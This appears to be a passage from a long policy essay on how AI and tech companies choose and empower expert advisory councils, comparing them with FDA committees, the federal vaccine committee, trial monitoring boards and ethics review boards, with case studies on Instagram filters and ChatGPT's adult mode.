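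People can check a council's independence by looking up who paid whom, but before anyone can judge its balance, someone has to decide which question it should be balanced on, which views are the main ones, and how many seats each should get. For example, eight psychologists might split evenly over whether a chatbot should remember a teenager's conversations but all agree that teenagers should have the chatbot. If a tenth of the field objects to the product, giving objectors half the seats overstates their share fivefold, while giving them none leaves out a view that hundreds of experts may hold.

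### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of US government advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. It also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. Committees must announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes.

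The Act covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice from people outside government. In 1989 the Supreme Court read "uses" narrowly. It held that the Act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about judicial candidates, because the association had created the committee and ran it. OpenAI's council is even further outside the Act, since a private company both convenes it and receives its advice. Under the 1989 ruling, the Act probably wouldn't apply even if a federal agency asked the council for its opinion.

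The Act doesn't list the points of view that a committee needs. The agency decides, and judges have disagreed about whether they can overrule it. In 1983 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a presidential commission on cutting government costs, which consisted mostly of business executives. An anti-hunger group complained that nobody on it spoke for people who relied on food programmes. The court accepted that executives suited the commission's function, which was to bring private-sector management skills to government. Six years later the same court heard a complaint that a committee on food safety lacked consumer advocates. One of the three judges found the committee balanced, one thought that courts had no standard by which to decide, and one would have ruled for the consumer advocates. Since then, an appeals court in New Orleans has held that judges can enforce the balance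 requirement, while one in San Francisco has held, in a case about trade committees, that they can't.

Challengers have won when the imbalance was extreme. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because every commissioner came from law enforcement. The judge later let the commission publish its report with a notice that the commission hadn't complied with the Act.

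The companies' best defence of panels without opponents is that the panel's function is only to improve a design, which resembles the 1983 ruling. Whoever defines a panel's function therefore largely decides what counts as balance, and the company defines the function of its expert council.

### The November 2025 meeting on AI therapy devices

The closest public counterpart to the companies' councils is the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA releases roster of digital health advisory committee* describes how the FDA first filled the committee through an open call for technical experts. The agency had separately sought consumer and industry representatives. It still invites nominations of experts "with minimal conflicts of interest" on its *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*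 page. Anyone can suggest a name, but the FDA's commissioner or a delegate chooses the nine core voting members and can add temporary ones to suit the topic. Under the committee's charter, members serve up to four years, and consumer and industry representatives can't vote.

The FDA's *Panel Roster* (2025) gives each participant's name, employer and role. The chair, Ami Bhatt, came from the American College of Cardiology, and the voting members included a computer scientist from Emory University and a vice president of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. The roster gives more information than Meta publishes about its AI council, but like OpenAI's biographies, it doesn't show whether any member thought teenagers should be kept away from AI therapists.

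The committee's procedures were far more open than a company council's. In *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), published eight weeks before the meeting, the FDA promised a live webcast, a public file for written comments, and background papers at least two business days beforehand if possible. Members would receive every comment that arrived by 17 October. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists a conflict-of-interest statement ten minutes into the day.

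The FDA still controlled the questions. Its signed minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record that Bhatt said at the start that the meeting wouldn't focus on widely available AI tools. That excluded general chatbots, the main subject of OpenAI's council's work. Members instead considered a hypothetical product, which FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as prescription software for adults aged 22 and over that imitates a conversation with a therapist. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression, and the patient refuses therapy but is willing to try the software.

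The FDA asked about this device's benefits, its risks, the evidence it would need before sale and the monitoring it would need afterwards. It then asked members to consider several extensions:

- selling it without a prescription to people with a diagnosis
- letting it diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved
- letting it do the same for several conditions related to sadness
- offering it to patients aged 21 and under

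The extensions gave members natural places to object, although none of these questions was whether AI therapists should exist. Members accepted that a prescription device could widen access to care, and wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list. They thought every sale without a prescription was much riskier, and for people who already had a diagnosis, they would consider such sales only in mild cases. They thought current AI couldn't reliably do what diagnosis requires, such as ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts.

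The two official records differ on young people. The summary written within a day mentions benefits, such as coping tools for teenagers whose parents resist therapy, and calls for large trials and advice from child psychiatrists. The signed minutes add that the committee felt "strong discomfort" with any future non-prescription or autonomous use by this group. Someone who read only the summary would have missed the committee's most serious objection. The difference may reflect only haste, but outsiders can find it because the FDA published both documents. They can't make this comparison for OpenAI's council. Two scientists writing for UC Riverside (2025) called its members "genuinely credible" but described their advice as "closed-door".

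The public hearing brought in views that the FDA hadn't selected. The agency had said it might choose speakers by lottery if too many people applied. Six of the 16 presentations were by people from technology or digital-health companies. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that low-risk products like Ash shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted autonomous AI therapy kept from children and adolescents until trials had shown it to be safe and effective in adults. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, opposed any non-prescription device for major depression.

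The committee can learn from a hearing like this which arguments exist, but not how many experts accept them, because people with a product or a cause are most likely to apply to speak. Speakers have no vote. The committee only advises, although the FDA generally follows its committees' recommendations, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2025).

### The replacement of the vaccine committee

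Someone still chooses the members when a government appoints a committee, as another federal committee shows. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy wrote in the Wall Street Journal that conflicts of interest plagued the committee, that it rubber-stamped vaccines and that replacing every member would restore public trust. He added that without the dismissals the Trump administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028.

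The complaint about conflicts concerns independence, but the evidence for it was thin, and the USC study found few financial conflicts among the committee's members. The remark about 2028 concerns who chooses the members. Their staggered terms make it harder for one administration to pick the whole committee at once.

Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, including Robert Malone, a prominent critic of mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, and Vicky Pebsworth, who was linked to a group that campaigns against vaccine mandates. Another, Cody Meissner, a paediatrician who had served on the committee before, was closer to mainstream opinion. Malone and another new member, Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, so the new committee also had financial ties, in this case to people suing a vaccine maker.

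Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician who had voted to confirm Kennedy, objected that many new members lacked experience with vaccines and some might be biased against them. The dismissed members warned in a medical journal that the committee had lost its accumulated knowledge. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

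A defender of the change could say that the old committee was unbalanced, because many parents doubt some vaccines and nobody on it represented them. The Act requires balance among "points of view" but does not specify whether these are the views of specialists or of the public. Medical organisations could reply that the committee's job is to assess scientific evidence, so it should reflect the range of opinion among people able to do that. An AI council would face the same ambiguity, since parents may object to chatbots for teenagers much more or much less often than psychologists do.

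The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over changes to Covid-19 vaccine recommendations, and they later extended the case to the new committee. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. He found that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act in the way he remade the committee. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to overturn it. The Act still let the medical groups challenge the membership in court, but nobody could use it against a company that replaced its whole council with supporters.

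### The FDA's invited panels

The FDA has also consulted experts outside its standing committees. In 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, convened a series of one-day panels on subjects including talc, hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. The agency chose the speakers for each panel and broadcast the discussions, but it didn't follow the usual process for an advisory committee. Agencies can lawfully do this if they want each person's opinion and don't ask the group for joint advice.

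The July panel on antidepressants had ten members. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called it "alarmingly unbalanced" and said that only one member had argued for the drugs' importance in pregnancy. If half of the relevant specialists shared that member's view, a random panel of ten would include one or none who did about 1% of the time. The true share is probably higher, given the college's support for the drugs, so chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance.

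Most members of the menopause panel favoured wider use of hormones, as Makary had in a book the year before. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove prominent warnings from many hormone products. The panel may have been right about the warnings, but its support was weak evidence for removing them, because an official with a known opinion had invited people who mostly shared it.

Both panels met in public, so critics could count the speakers on each side and see the imbalance within hours, but meeting in public didn't correct it.

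### A coalition of critics

Critics of AI companies also choose whom to invite. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. It was invitation only, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), and the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with a research centre at the university and three other organisations. Two of those three are the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay, which has criticised ChatGPT for Teens.

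Fairplay (2026) announced in February that it was joining the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, and a Fairplay lawyer looked forward to research into "the threat that AI poses". By October the group was called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, but the word "Harms" was still in the headline of its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

The speakers included Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general; Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines; and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. The American Psychological Association and the National Institutes of Health sent representatives, as did a law centre that acts for people suing social media companies. SmarterArticles names no speaker from an AI developer, although the participants' plan includes coordination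 with industry.

They agreed on seven areas that urgently need research. Most leave the answer open. A study of chatbots and relationships, for instance, could find that a lonely teenager benefits. But the list includes "addictive-like" use and deaths, and has no heading for access to care, which the FDA's committee considered the main benefit of AI therapy.

An outsider should therefore discount the coalition's warnings about AI as they would a sympathetic panel's praise. Its agreement that AI threatens mental health is weak evidence of what psychologists in general think, while a finding that some chatbot helped teenagers would be striking. The coalition's lean is easier to allow for than a company council's, because the coalition describes its own literature review as a joint effort "to bridge research and advocacy". A journalist who cited the conference as the profession's verdict would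 still be repeating Facebook's mistake with its Messenger Kids advisers.

### Seats reserved for opponents

One way to prevent a one-sided panel is to reserve seats. The FDA's *Final Meeting Roster* (2025) for its Pediatric Advisory Committee lists separate seats for representatives of consumers, patients' families, industry and children's health organisations. A Johnson & Johnson executive held the industry seat but had no vote. Congress went further with the National Organic Standards Board, which advises on the rules for organic food. By law, its 15 seats include four for organic farmers, three for environmentalists and three for consumer or public-interest groups.

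Reserving seats for different interest groups doesn't guarantee a range of opinions. A patient's mother, for example, may want a drug approved faster than its manufacturer does. Members may also not represent their group well. Campaigners complained that officials had given farmers' seats on the organic board to employees of large food businesses, and Kanter and Mankowitz's study of drug committees found that some patient and consumer representatives belonged to organisations that took money from drug companies.

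An AI company that wanted to reserve seats for opponents would have to decide who counts as an opponent. If it counted anyone who had criticised ChatGPT, it could advertise its council as balanced even if no member objected to the product itself.

Reserved seats can also create a false balance in the opponents' favour. If 5% of child psychologists rejected all chatbots for teenagers, a randomly chosen panel of eight would include, on average, fewer than one of them. Giving them four seats would make a fringe position look like the view of half the profession. A survey of the field would show whether this was happening. Without a survey, a single reserved seat is easier to defend than four, provided the company explains that it chose the member to argue a position rather than to represent a share of experts.

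### Nomination by professional bodies

A company could instead let outside organisations pick the members. The FDA does a version of this for industry representatives. According to FDA's *Industry Representative Pool for the Interests of the Medical Device Industry*, the agency asked interested industry organisations to select a pool of candidates, and the commissioner or a delegate can choose a temporary non-voting member from that pool for each topic.

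One of the representatives was Andy Molnar, head of a trade association called the Digital Therapeutics Alliance (Hagen, *Digital Therapeutics Alliance CEO joins FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*). Molnar also spoke at the November 2025 meeting, but in the public hearing, where he asked for consistent oversight and clear labels that separate medical tools from wellness apps. Many critics of the industry would agree with both measures, which would also help the alliance's members, whose products compete with unregulated apps.

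Anthropic's partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention is the nearest example of outside nomination among AI companies, because the association convenes the experts. But Anthropic chose the association, and a company can choose a nominator whose views it likes.

Professional bodies have their own positions. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum, a policy director at the APA, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. An organisation that holds this view might nominate people who share it. Its nominees would be independent of the AI company but might not differ much in opinion. Professional bodies also tend to nominate senior people, and in social media research the most prominent authors were the most likely to have industry ties.

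The members of a panel with one nominee each from societies of psychologists, psychiatrists, paediatricians and school counsellors might all hold the same opinion, despite the apparent balance, if all four societies had endorsed the same policy on chatbots. Asking each society for two people who disagree with each other would be an easy precaution.

### Drawing lots from a qualified pool

A lottery prevents anyone from picking individual members for their views, but it can't correct a biased pool. If half of a large pool of qualified experts objects to a product, a panel of eight drawn at random from it will include at least two objectors 96% of the time. If the company set the qualifications so that only a fifth of the pool objected, that chance would fall to 50%. A requirement such as "experience of building digital products for young people" could reduce the share of objectors without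 mentioning anyone's opinion.

Governments have used lotteries mainly to choose ordinary citizens. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion among other subjects, had 99 members recruited at random to resemble the adult population. The members heard from experts, whom the organisers chose without a lottery.

The closest example of drawing lots among qualified people comes from American finance. When investors have disputes with their brokers, the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, generates random lists of arbitrators from its roster, and each side strikes out names and ranks the rest. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that arbitrators with industry-friendly records were about 40% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Brokerage firms make better use of their strikes because they go through the process repeatedly and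 know the arbitrators' records, while most customers don't. A company allowed to reject a few of the experts drawn for its council would have a similar advantage, and no opposing side could reject experts in turn.

Refusals can also unbalance the panel. Suppose half the experts in the pool are objectors, and they accept invitations half as often as the others. If the company replaces everyone who declines with the next name drawn, objectors will make up a third of the panel on average instead of half.

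Even a fair lottery often produces a lopsided panel. When the field is evenly divided, 29% of random eight-member panels have at least six members from one side. The company could truthfully say it chose such a panel at random, and readers might assume that most of the profession agrees with the panel's majority. A larger panel would reduce the risk. So would drawing four members from each side, but then someone would have to ask every expert in the pool for an opinion beforehand and decide which opinions belong to which side.

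## Advice, approval and the power to stop a launch

A company could appoint a balanced panel of independent experts and then ignore it. What an objection achieves depends on what the company must do after hearing it, and a panel can have any of four grades of power:

- Being informed: the company tells the panel what it has decided.
- Being consulted: the company asks for the panel's opinion before deciding, but can disregard it without explanation.
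- Advice that the company must answer in public: the company can still refuse, but has to give its reasons where everyone can read them.
- Binding approval: the launch can't go ahead without the panel's consent.

The same body can have binding power over some decisions and only advisory power over others. Meta's Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy the board can only make recommendations, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

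From what OpenAI and Meta have disclosed, their expert councils are at most consulted. It can be hard to tell whether a company consulted a panel or only informed it, because a company that presents a finished plan and invites comments will probably call that consultation. A useful test is whether the company announced the feature, or told its staff to build it, before the panel heard about it.

A panel's power also affects what outsiders can learn from a launch. If the panel's approval is binding, they can infer that it consented, but a company that only consults its panel can make the same public announcement whether the panel supported the launch or unanimously opposed it. Two disputes between a company and experts it had chosen have nevertheless become public.

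### Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters

In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned photo filters that imitated the effects of cosmetic surgery. Internal emails about what to do next came out in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media had harmed a young Californian. She had joined Instagram at nine and said its beauty filters contributed to her body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

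Instagram's policy, communications and wellbeing teams wanted to keep the ban on the filters while they gathered more data on potential harms to teenage girls, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that people would "rightly" accuse the company of "putting growth over responsibility" if it lifted the ban. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to lift the ban but stop the app from recommending the filters. The emails described this option as "a notable well-being risk" but less damaging to user growth.

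Meta had also asked 18 experts about the filters. *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Education Week, calls them external experts and reports that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said all 18 had raised concerns. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) says Meta "convened its own panel", which advised that the filters could have a negative effect on teenage girls. Both descriptions can be true if Meta chose experts from outside the company. Neither account reports that the experts found the filters had caused harm or asked Meta to ban them. Both rely on the plaintiff's lawyers, who had an interest in making the warning sound as clear as possible.

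All 18 experts raised concerns. If only half the experts in the field had been worried, 18 chosen at random would all have raised concerns about once in 262,000 tries, but if 90% had been worried, it would have happened 15% of the time. Almost any specialist in body image who is asked what might go wrong with a surgery filter will think of something, though, so an expert could raise concerns without being very worried. It's also unclear who at Meta chose the experts. If the teams that wanted to keep the ban chose them, they may have looked for people who shared their worries, which would have biased the advice against the filters.

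In a complaint against Meta that became public in 2023, Massachusetts had already alleged that Zuckerberg rejected a ban on the filters in 2020 because people wanted them and he had seen no data showing harm. He defended the decision to the Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026, saying that there hadn't been enough evidence of harm and that he had a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves. According to Hinchliffe, Meta had concluded that removing the filters altogether would be too "paternalistic".

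Zuckerberg gave similar reasons in a deposition recorded in 2025, which jurors in a separate New Mexico case watched in March 2026. According to *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026), he said there was always pressure on Meta to "censor our services" and that the "anecdotal examples" people had used didn't convince him. It isn't clear whether he counted the experts' opinions among these examples.

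Meta chose a compromise. It allowed filters that altered faces but wouldn't make or recommend them, and it still banned those that openly promoted cosmetic surgery. One employee told Zuckerberg by email that she would support his decision but wanted it on record that "I don't think it's the right call". Some of the experts may have agreed with her, while others may have thought the restrictions answered their concerns. Meta clearly overruled its own teams, who wanted to keep the ban, but whether it overruled its experts depends on what they had recommended. A settlement Meta reached in 2026 bars some face-altering filters.

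### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT and promised it for December. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI later moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, by then known as adult mode. The members unanimously opposed it, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite such concerns, so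 it had in effect informed the council rather than consulted it.

The council probably didn't hold a formal vote. The Decoder writes in its introduction that the members "reportedly voted unanimously", but its fuller account describes them pushing back at a briefing. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same investigation, says eight members were unanimous in warning the company. An earlier Journal report said the council asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. None of these accounts mentions a motion or a vote count, and OpenAI has published no minutes. The reports of unanimity may therefore rest on the memory of someone in the room, who could have mistaken a member's silence for opposition.

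The council's first objection concerns adults using adult mode as OpenAI intended, so no age check would resolve it. A good enough check could in principle resolve the second, although the members seem to have doubted that one was possible. Adult mode is only one feature of ChatGPT, but the council objected to the feature itself, at least for the first reason.

The figures on age prediction supported the second ground. OpenAI planned to rely on its age-estimation system, which at one point was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the around 100 million users under 18 each week. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but other minors could have borrowed a parent's account. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. It could have misclassified fewer minors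 by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would have locked out more adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% and applies it to all users, so the two figures may come from different tests.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. A spokesperson told Android Authority that the company wanted to focus on "a higher priority for more users", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. In mid-March, OpenAI still seemed set on releasing the feature. Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that it might launch in about a month, with text chats only, and that OpenAI called the content "smut rather than pornography".

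On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 OpenAI had neither cancelled the feature nor set a launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted explicit sexual content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

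People outside the council also wanted OpenAI to drop the chatbot, so the council's advice may not explain the decision on its own. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Employees worried about compulsive use and about chats displacing real relationships. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The Next Web includes the advisers among those who forced the retreat, while Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentions only employees and investors.

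The timing also counts against the council's influence, because OpenAI was still preparing the launch two months after the January briefing. However, the research OpenAI promised in March is about emotional attachment, the council's first ground for objecting. The Journal's reporting may also have made the objection harder to dismiss, since launching after mid-March would have meant publicly defying the company's own wellbeing experts. The council may have contributed to the decision, but the record doesn't show that OpenAI would have launched the feature without the council's objection.

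Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was one of the employees who opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, around the time of the council's briefing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports, citing the Journal, that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". The timing is consistent with both accounts, and nobody has published evidence that shows which is true.

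### What the objections say about selection

A defender of company-chosen councils could cite these disputes as proof that selection doesn't matter, since Meta and OpenAI picked the experts who objected. One dispute would be enough to refute the worry about selection if the worry were that such experts never oppose the company. The adult-mode dispute counts particularly against the view that experts who build digital tools, or who accept a seat from OpenAI, will go along with whatever OpenAI proposes.

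The more serious worry is that these experts object less often than their field would, which could be true even if they all objected to one feature. Suppose every feature has a risk between 0 and 10, and each expert objects when the risk passes a personal limit. In the wider field the limits are spread evenly from 2 to 8, but the company has chosen people with limits from 6 to 8. Everyone on the panel and in the field would object to a feature with a risk of 9. If the risk were 5, half the field would object but nobody on the panel would. Adult mode was probably nearer to 9, since it drew criticism from people as different as the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and some of OpenAI's own staff disliked it.

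The council's objection is still useful to someone assessing adult mode. As the earlier Bayesian calculation showed, an objection from a sympathetic panel is strong evidence against a feature. But readers can infer little from it about how the council responded to parental controls or ChatGPT for Teens.

Outsiders also know about these two disputes only because of a leak and some lawsuits. People leak a council's revolt over erotica because newspapers will print it. They are unlikely to leak a milder objection, such as two of eight psychologists wanting a distress alert to wait for a clinician's review. Suppose each mild objection has a 1% chance of becoming public. If a council raised 50 of them, there would still be about a 60% chance that outsiders never heard of one. The lack of reported mild objections therefore fits a council that constantly objects and loses as well as one that hardly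 ever objects.

To tell these apart, someone would need to know how many features the company took to its council, how many the members objected to, and how the company responded to each objection. OpenAI could publish totals for all three without revealing any member's opinion or the details of an unreleased product.

### The case for leaving the decision with the company

Meta and OpenAI could give several reasons for keeping the final decision. The first is that the company has to answer to courts, regulators and shareholders for what its products do. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had told investors that the suits were among the main risks to its business. The council's members wouldn't pay the damages if OpenAI lost. If they had a veto, they could block a good feature without facing any consequences, and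 the company might try to blame them for a bad one they had approved.

This is a reason not to let a company use its council to avoid responsibility, but it doesn't rule out a veto, since drug makers are liable for their products even though they need a regulator's consent to sell them. In 2024 OpenAI accepted a check on its executives when it said that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee differs in an important way from an expert council because its members are directors with legal duties to the company, but the arrangement shows that OpenAI doesn't see a power to stop a launch as incompatible with responsibility.

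The companies' better argument is that wellbeing experts consider only part of the question. Psychologists can estimate how many users might become dependent on an erotic chatbot, but their training gives them no special authority on how much risk adults should be free to take. Altman defended that freedom when critics attacked the plan, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing its approach to R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg's "high bar" rests on the same principle. A council of clinicians with a veto might block anything that could hurt someone, because its members would get the blame for harms but no credit for other users' enjoyment.

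But the companies aren't neutral judges of freedom either. In its emails, Instagram weighed the options by their effect on user growth, and the Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase OpenAI's growth and revenue. When a decision would increase both users' freedom and the company's profit, outsiders can't tell which one motivated it. If the problem is that a wellbeing council knows only about wellbeing, a company could widen the membership instead of denying the council the power to stop a launch. The Oversight Board, for example, weighs free expression against harm, and its rulings on posts bind Meta. The argument from freedom is also weaker for minors, because most people think adults may limit the risks minors take.

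The companies' argument that the evidence is weak is the hardest to assess. Eighteen experts' concerns aren't data on harm, and experts have been wrong about new technology before. Zuckerberg could reasonably say that he had no study showing that the filters injured anyone. His teams could reply that they had wanted to keep the ban so that they could collect such data. Both sides agreed that the evidence was thin but disagreed about whether to keep the ban in the meantime.

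OpenAI eventually did the opposite of Meta. It cited the lack of hard data on intimate chats as a reason to hold back adult mode, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Weak evidence can support either a launch or a delay, depending on who has to prove their case. Meta's approach makes sense if a mistaken ban would do serious damage and any harm from the feature is easy to reverse. It makes less sense when the user is a 14-year-old girl with body dysmorphia, or when the company could test the feature on a small group first. A company that keeps the final decision can also choose its standard of proof after seeing which standard favours the launch.

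### Committees that can recommend stopping a drug trial

Medicine deals with this problem by setting the standard beforehand. Large drug trials usually have a data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians who examine the results while the trial is running. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, typically appoints them. They work roughly like this:

1. Before the trial begins, the committee and the sponsor agree in writing on when it will examine the data and what results should lead it to consider stopping.
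2. At each review, the members see which patients received the drug and how they are doing. The company's staff and the treating doctors generally don't.
3. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.
4. The sponsor decides.

The written rules protect against false alarms as well as reluctance to stop. If a drug does nothing and a committee reviews the data five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it will see a "significant" result at least once in about 14% of trials. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early reviews.

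These committees can only advise, but sponsors rarely go against their advice. The trial that revealed the deaths from flecainide stopped early because one of them recommended it. In December 2006 another committee told Pfizer that, in a trial of about 15,000 people, 82 patients taking its experimental cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, abandoned it within a day.

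Pfizer might have done the same after a warning from its own employees. But a company that continued a trial after a written warning about deaths would have a hard time defending itself to a regulator or a jury. The committee's advice gets much of its force from this, and from its members having seen data that the company's managers haven't. OpenAI's council had neither advantage in January 2026. Its members were advising people who knew more than they did about a product that didn't exist yet.

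A committee has more power if it can complain to someone other than the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board, organised by a US government institute, told both the company and the institute that it was concerned the figure relied on outdated information. The institute published the concern within a day, and AstraZeneca updated the figure to 76% later that week. The correction was small, but the public might never have known about the disagreement if the board had been able to write only to AstraZeneca.

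An AI company could copy the advance agreement without giving its council a veto. OpenAI could have agreed with its council not to launch adult mode until age prediction misclassified fewer than, say, 1% of minors. It would be harder to set a threshold for emotional dependence, which also worried the council, because there is no accepted measure of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, whereas researchers running a clinical trial can count deaths.

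### Ethics review boards and the fictitious device

Unlike expert councils, ethics review boards can stop the work they review. In the United States, a board must approve most research on human subjects before it starts if the government funds it or a company uses it to support an application to the FDA. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Under the federal rules, officials at the research institution can turn down a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused.

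Many boards belong to universities or hospitals. Others are businesses that review studies for a fee, and the sponsor or researcher can choose which one to hire. A commercial board known for refusing studies may lose customers. Defenders of these boards argue that they are often faster and more experienced than hospital committees whose members fit reviews around their other work, and that a board known for approving dangerous studies would also lose customers.

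In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on an undercover test of the system. Its investigators invented a company and a medical device, a gel to reduce scarring that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They wrote a proposal to test the gel on people and sent it to three commercial boards. Two rejected it on safety grounds. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it and described the gel in its records as "probably very safe". The board hadn't checked the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

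Coast said in its defence that GAO had deceived it, which was true. It isn't a review board's job to investigate fraud, and most sponsors don't invent products. But the other two boards read the same false proposal and saw that the study was dangerous. Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial review fails, and GAO didn't send the proposal to university boards for comparison.

The test does show why a veto can't solve the problem of sponsors choosing their own board. Each of the three boards had the power to stop the study, and two used it, but a sponsor could still have gone ahead with the third board's approval. If each board independently has a two-thirds chance of refusing a dangerous proposal, a sponsor who can try three boards has a 70% chance of finding at least one that approves it. The FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell each new board about earlier reviews,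 but dropped the idea in 2006.

An AI company with one standing council can't shop around in quite this way, but it doesn't need to, because it chooses the members before any feature comes up. Even if the sympathetic panel in the earlier example could block a launch, it would still let through 70% of bad features. The company could also truthfully say that an expert body with the power to stop the launch had allowed it, which would reassure most parents more than hearing that the company had asked for advice.

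Giving a council a veto could even make selection worse, because a company may have much more to lose from appointing a sceptic who can block a launch than one whose advice it can ignore. Meta risked little by asking 18 experts who all had misgivings about its filters, because Zuckerberg would still make the decision. If the experts' answer had been binding, Meta would have had a strong reason to find out what they thought before it invited them.

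## Resignation, removal and the closing of councils

A company that misjudges an expert when it picks a council can still change the membership later. It can decline to renew a term, replace a member or close the council, and members also resign. Any of these can add to the selection effect.

Outsiders can spot a resignation more easily than a decision not to renew a member's term. A member who resigns can publish the reasons, but a company doesn't have to say why it didn't offer another term, so a member whose term runs out may have nothing to announce.

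### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

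For a council member, the main advantage of resigning is that the public can hear about it. OpenAI's council objected to adult mode in private, and outsiders know this only because of a leak.

The disadvantage of resigning in protest is that it removes the objectors from the council. Suppose two of a council's eight members resign over a feature that the other six support. The company can then truthfully call its council unanimous. If it fills the two seats from a pool in which a fifth of candidates object to the feature, there is a 64% chance that neither new member does. Someone who didn't know about the resignations would find the new council's support more impressive than the old one's, although it is weaker evidence in the feature's favor.

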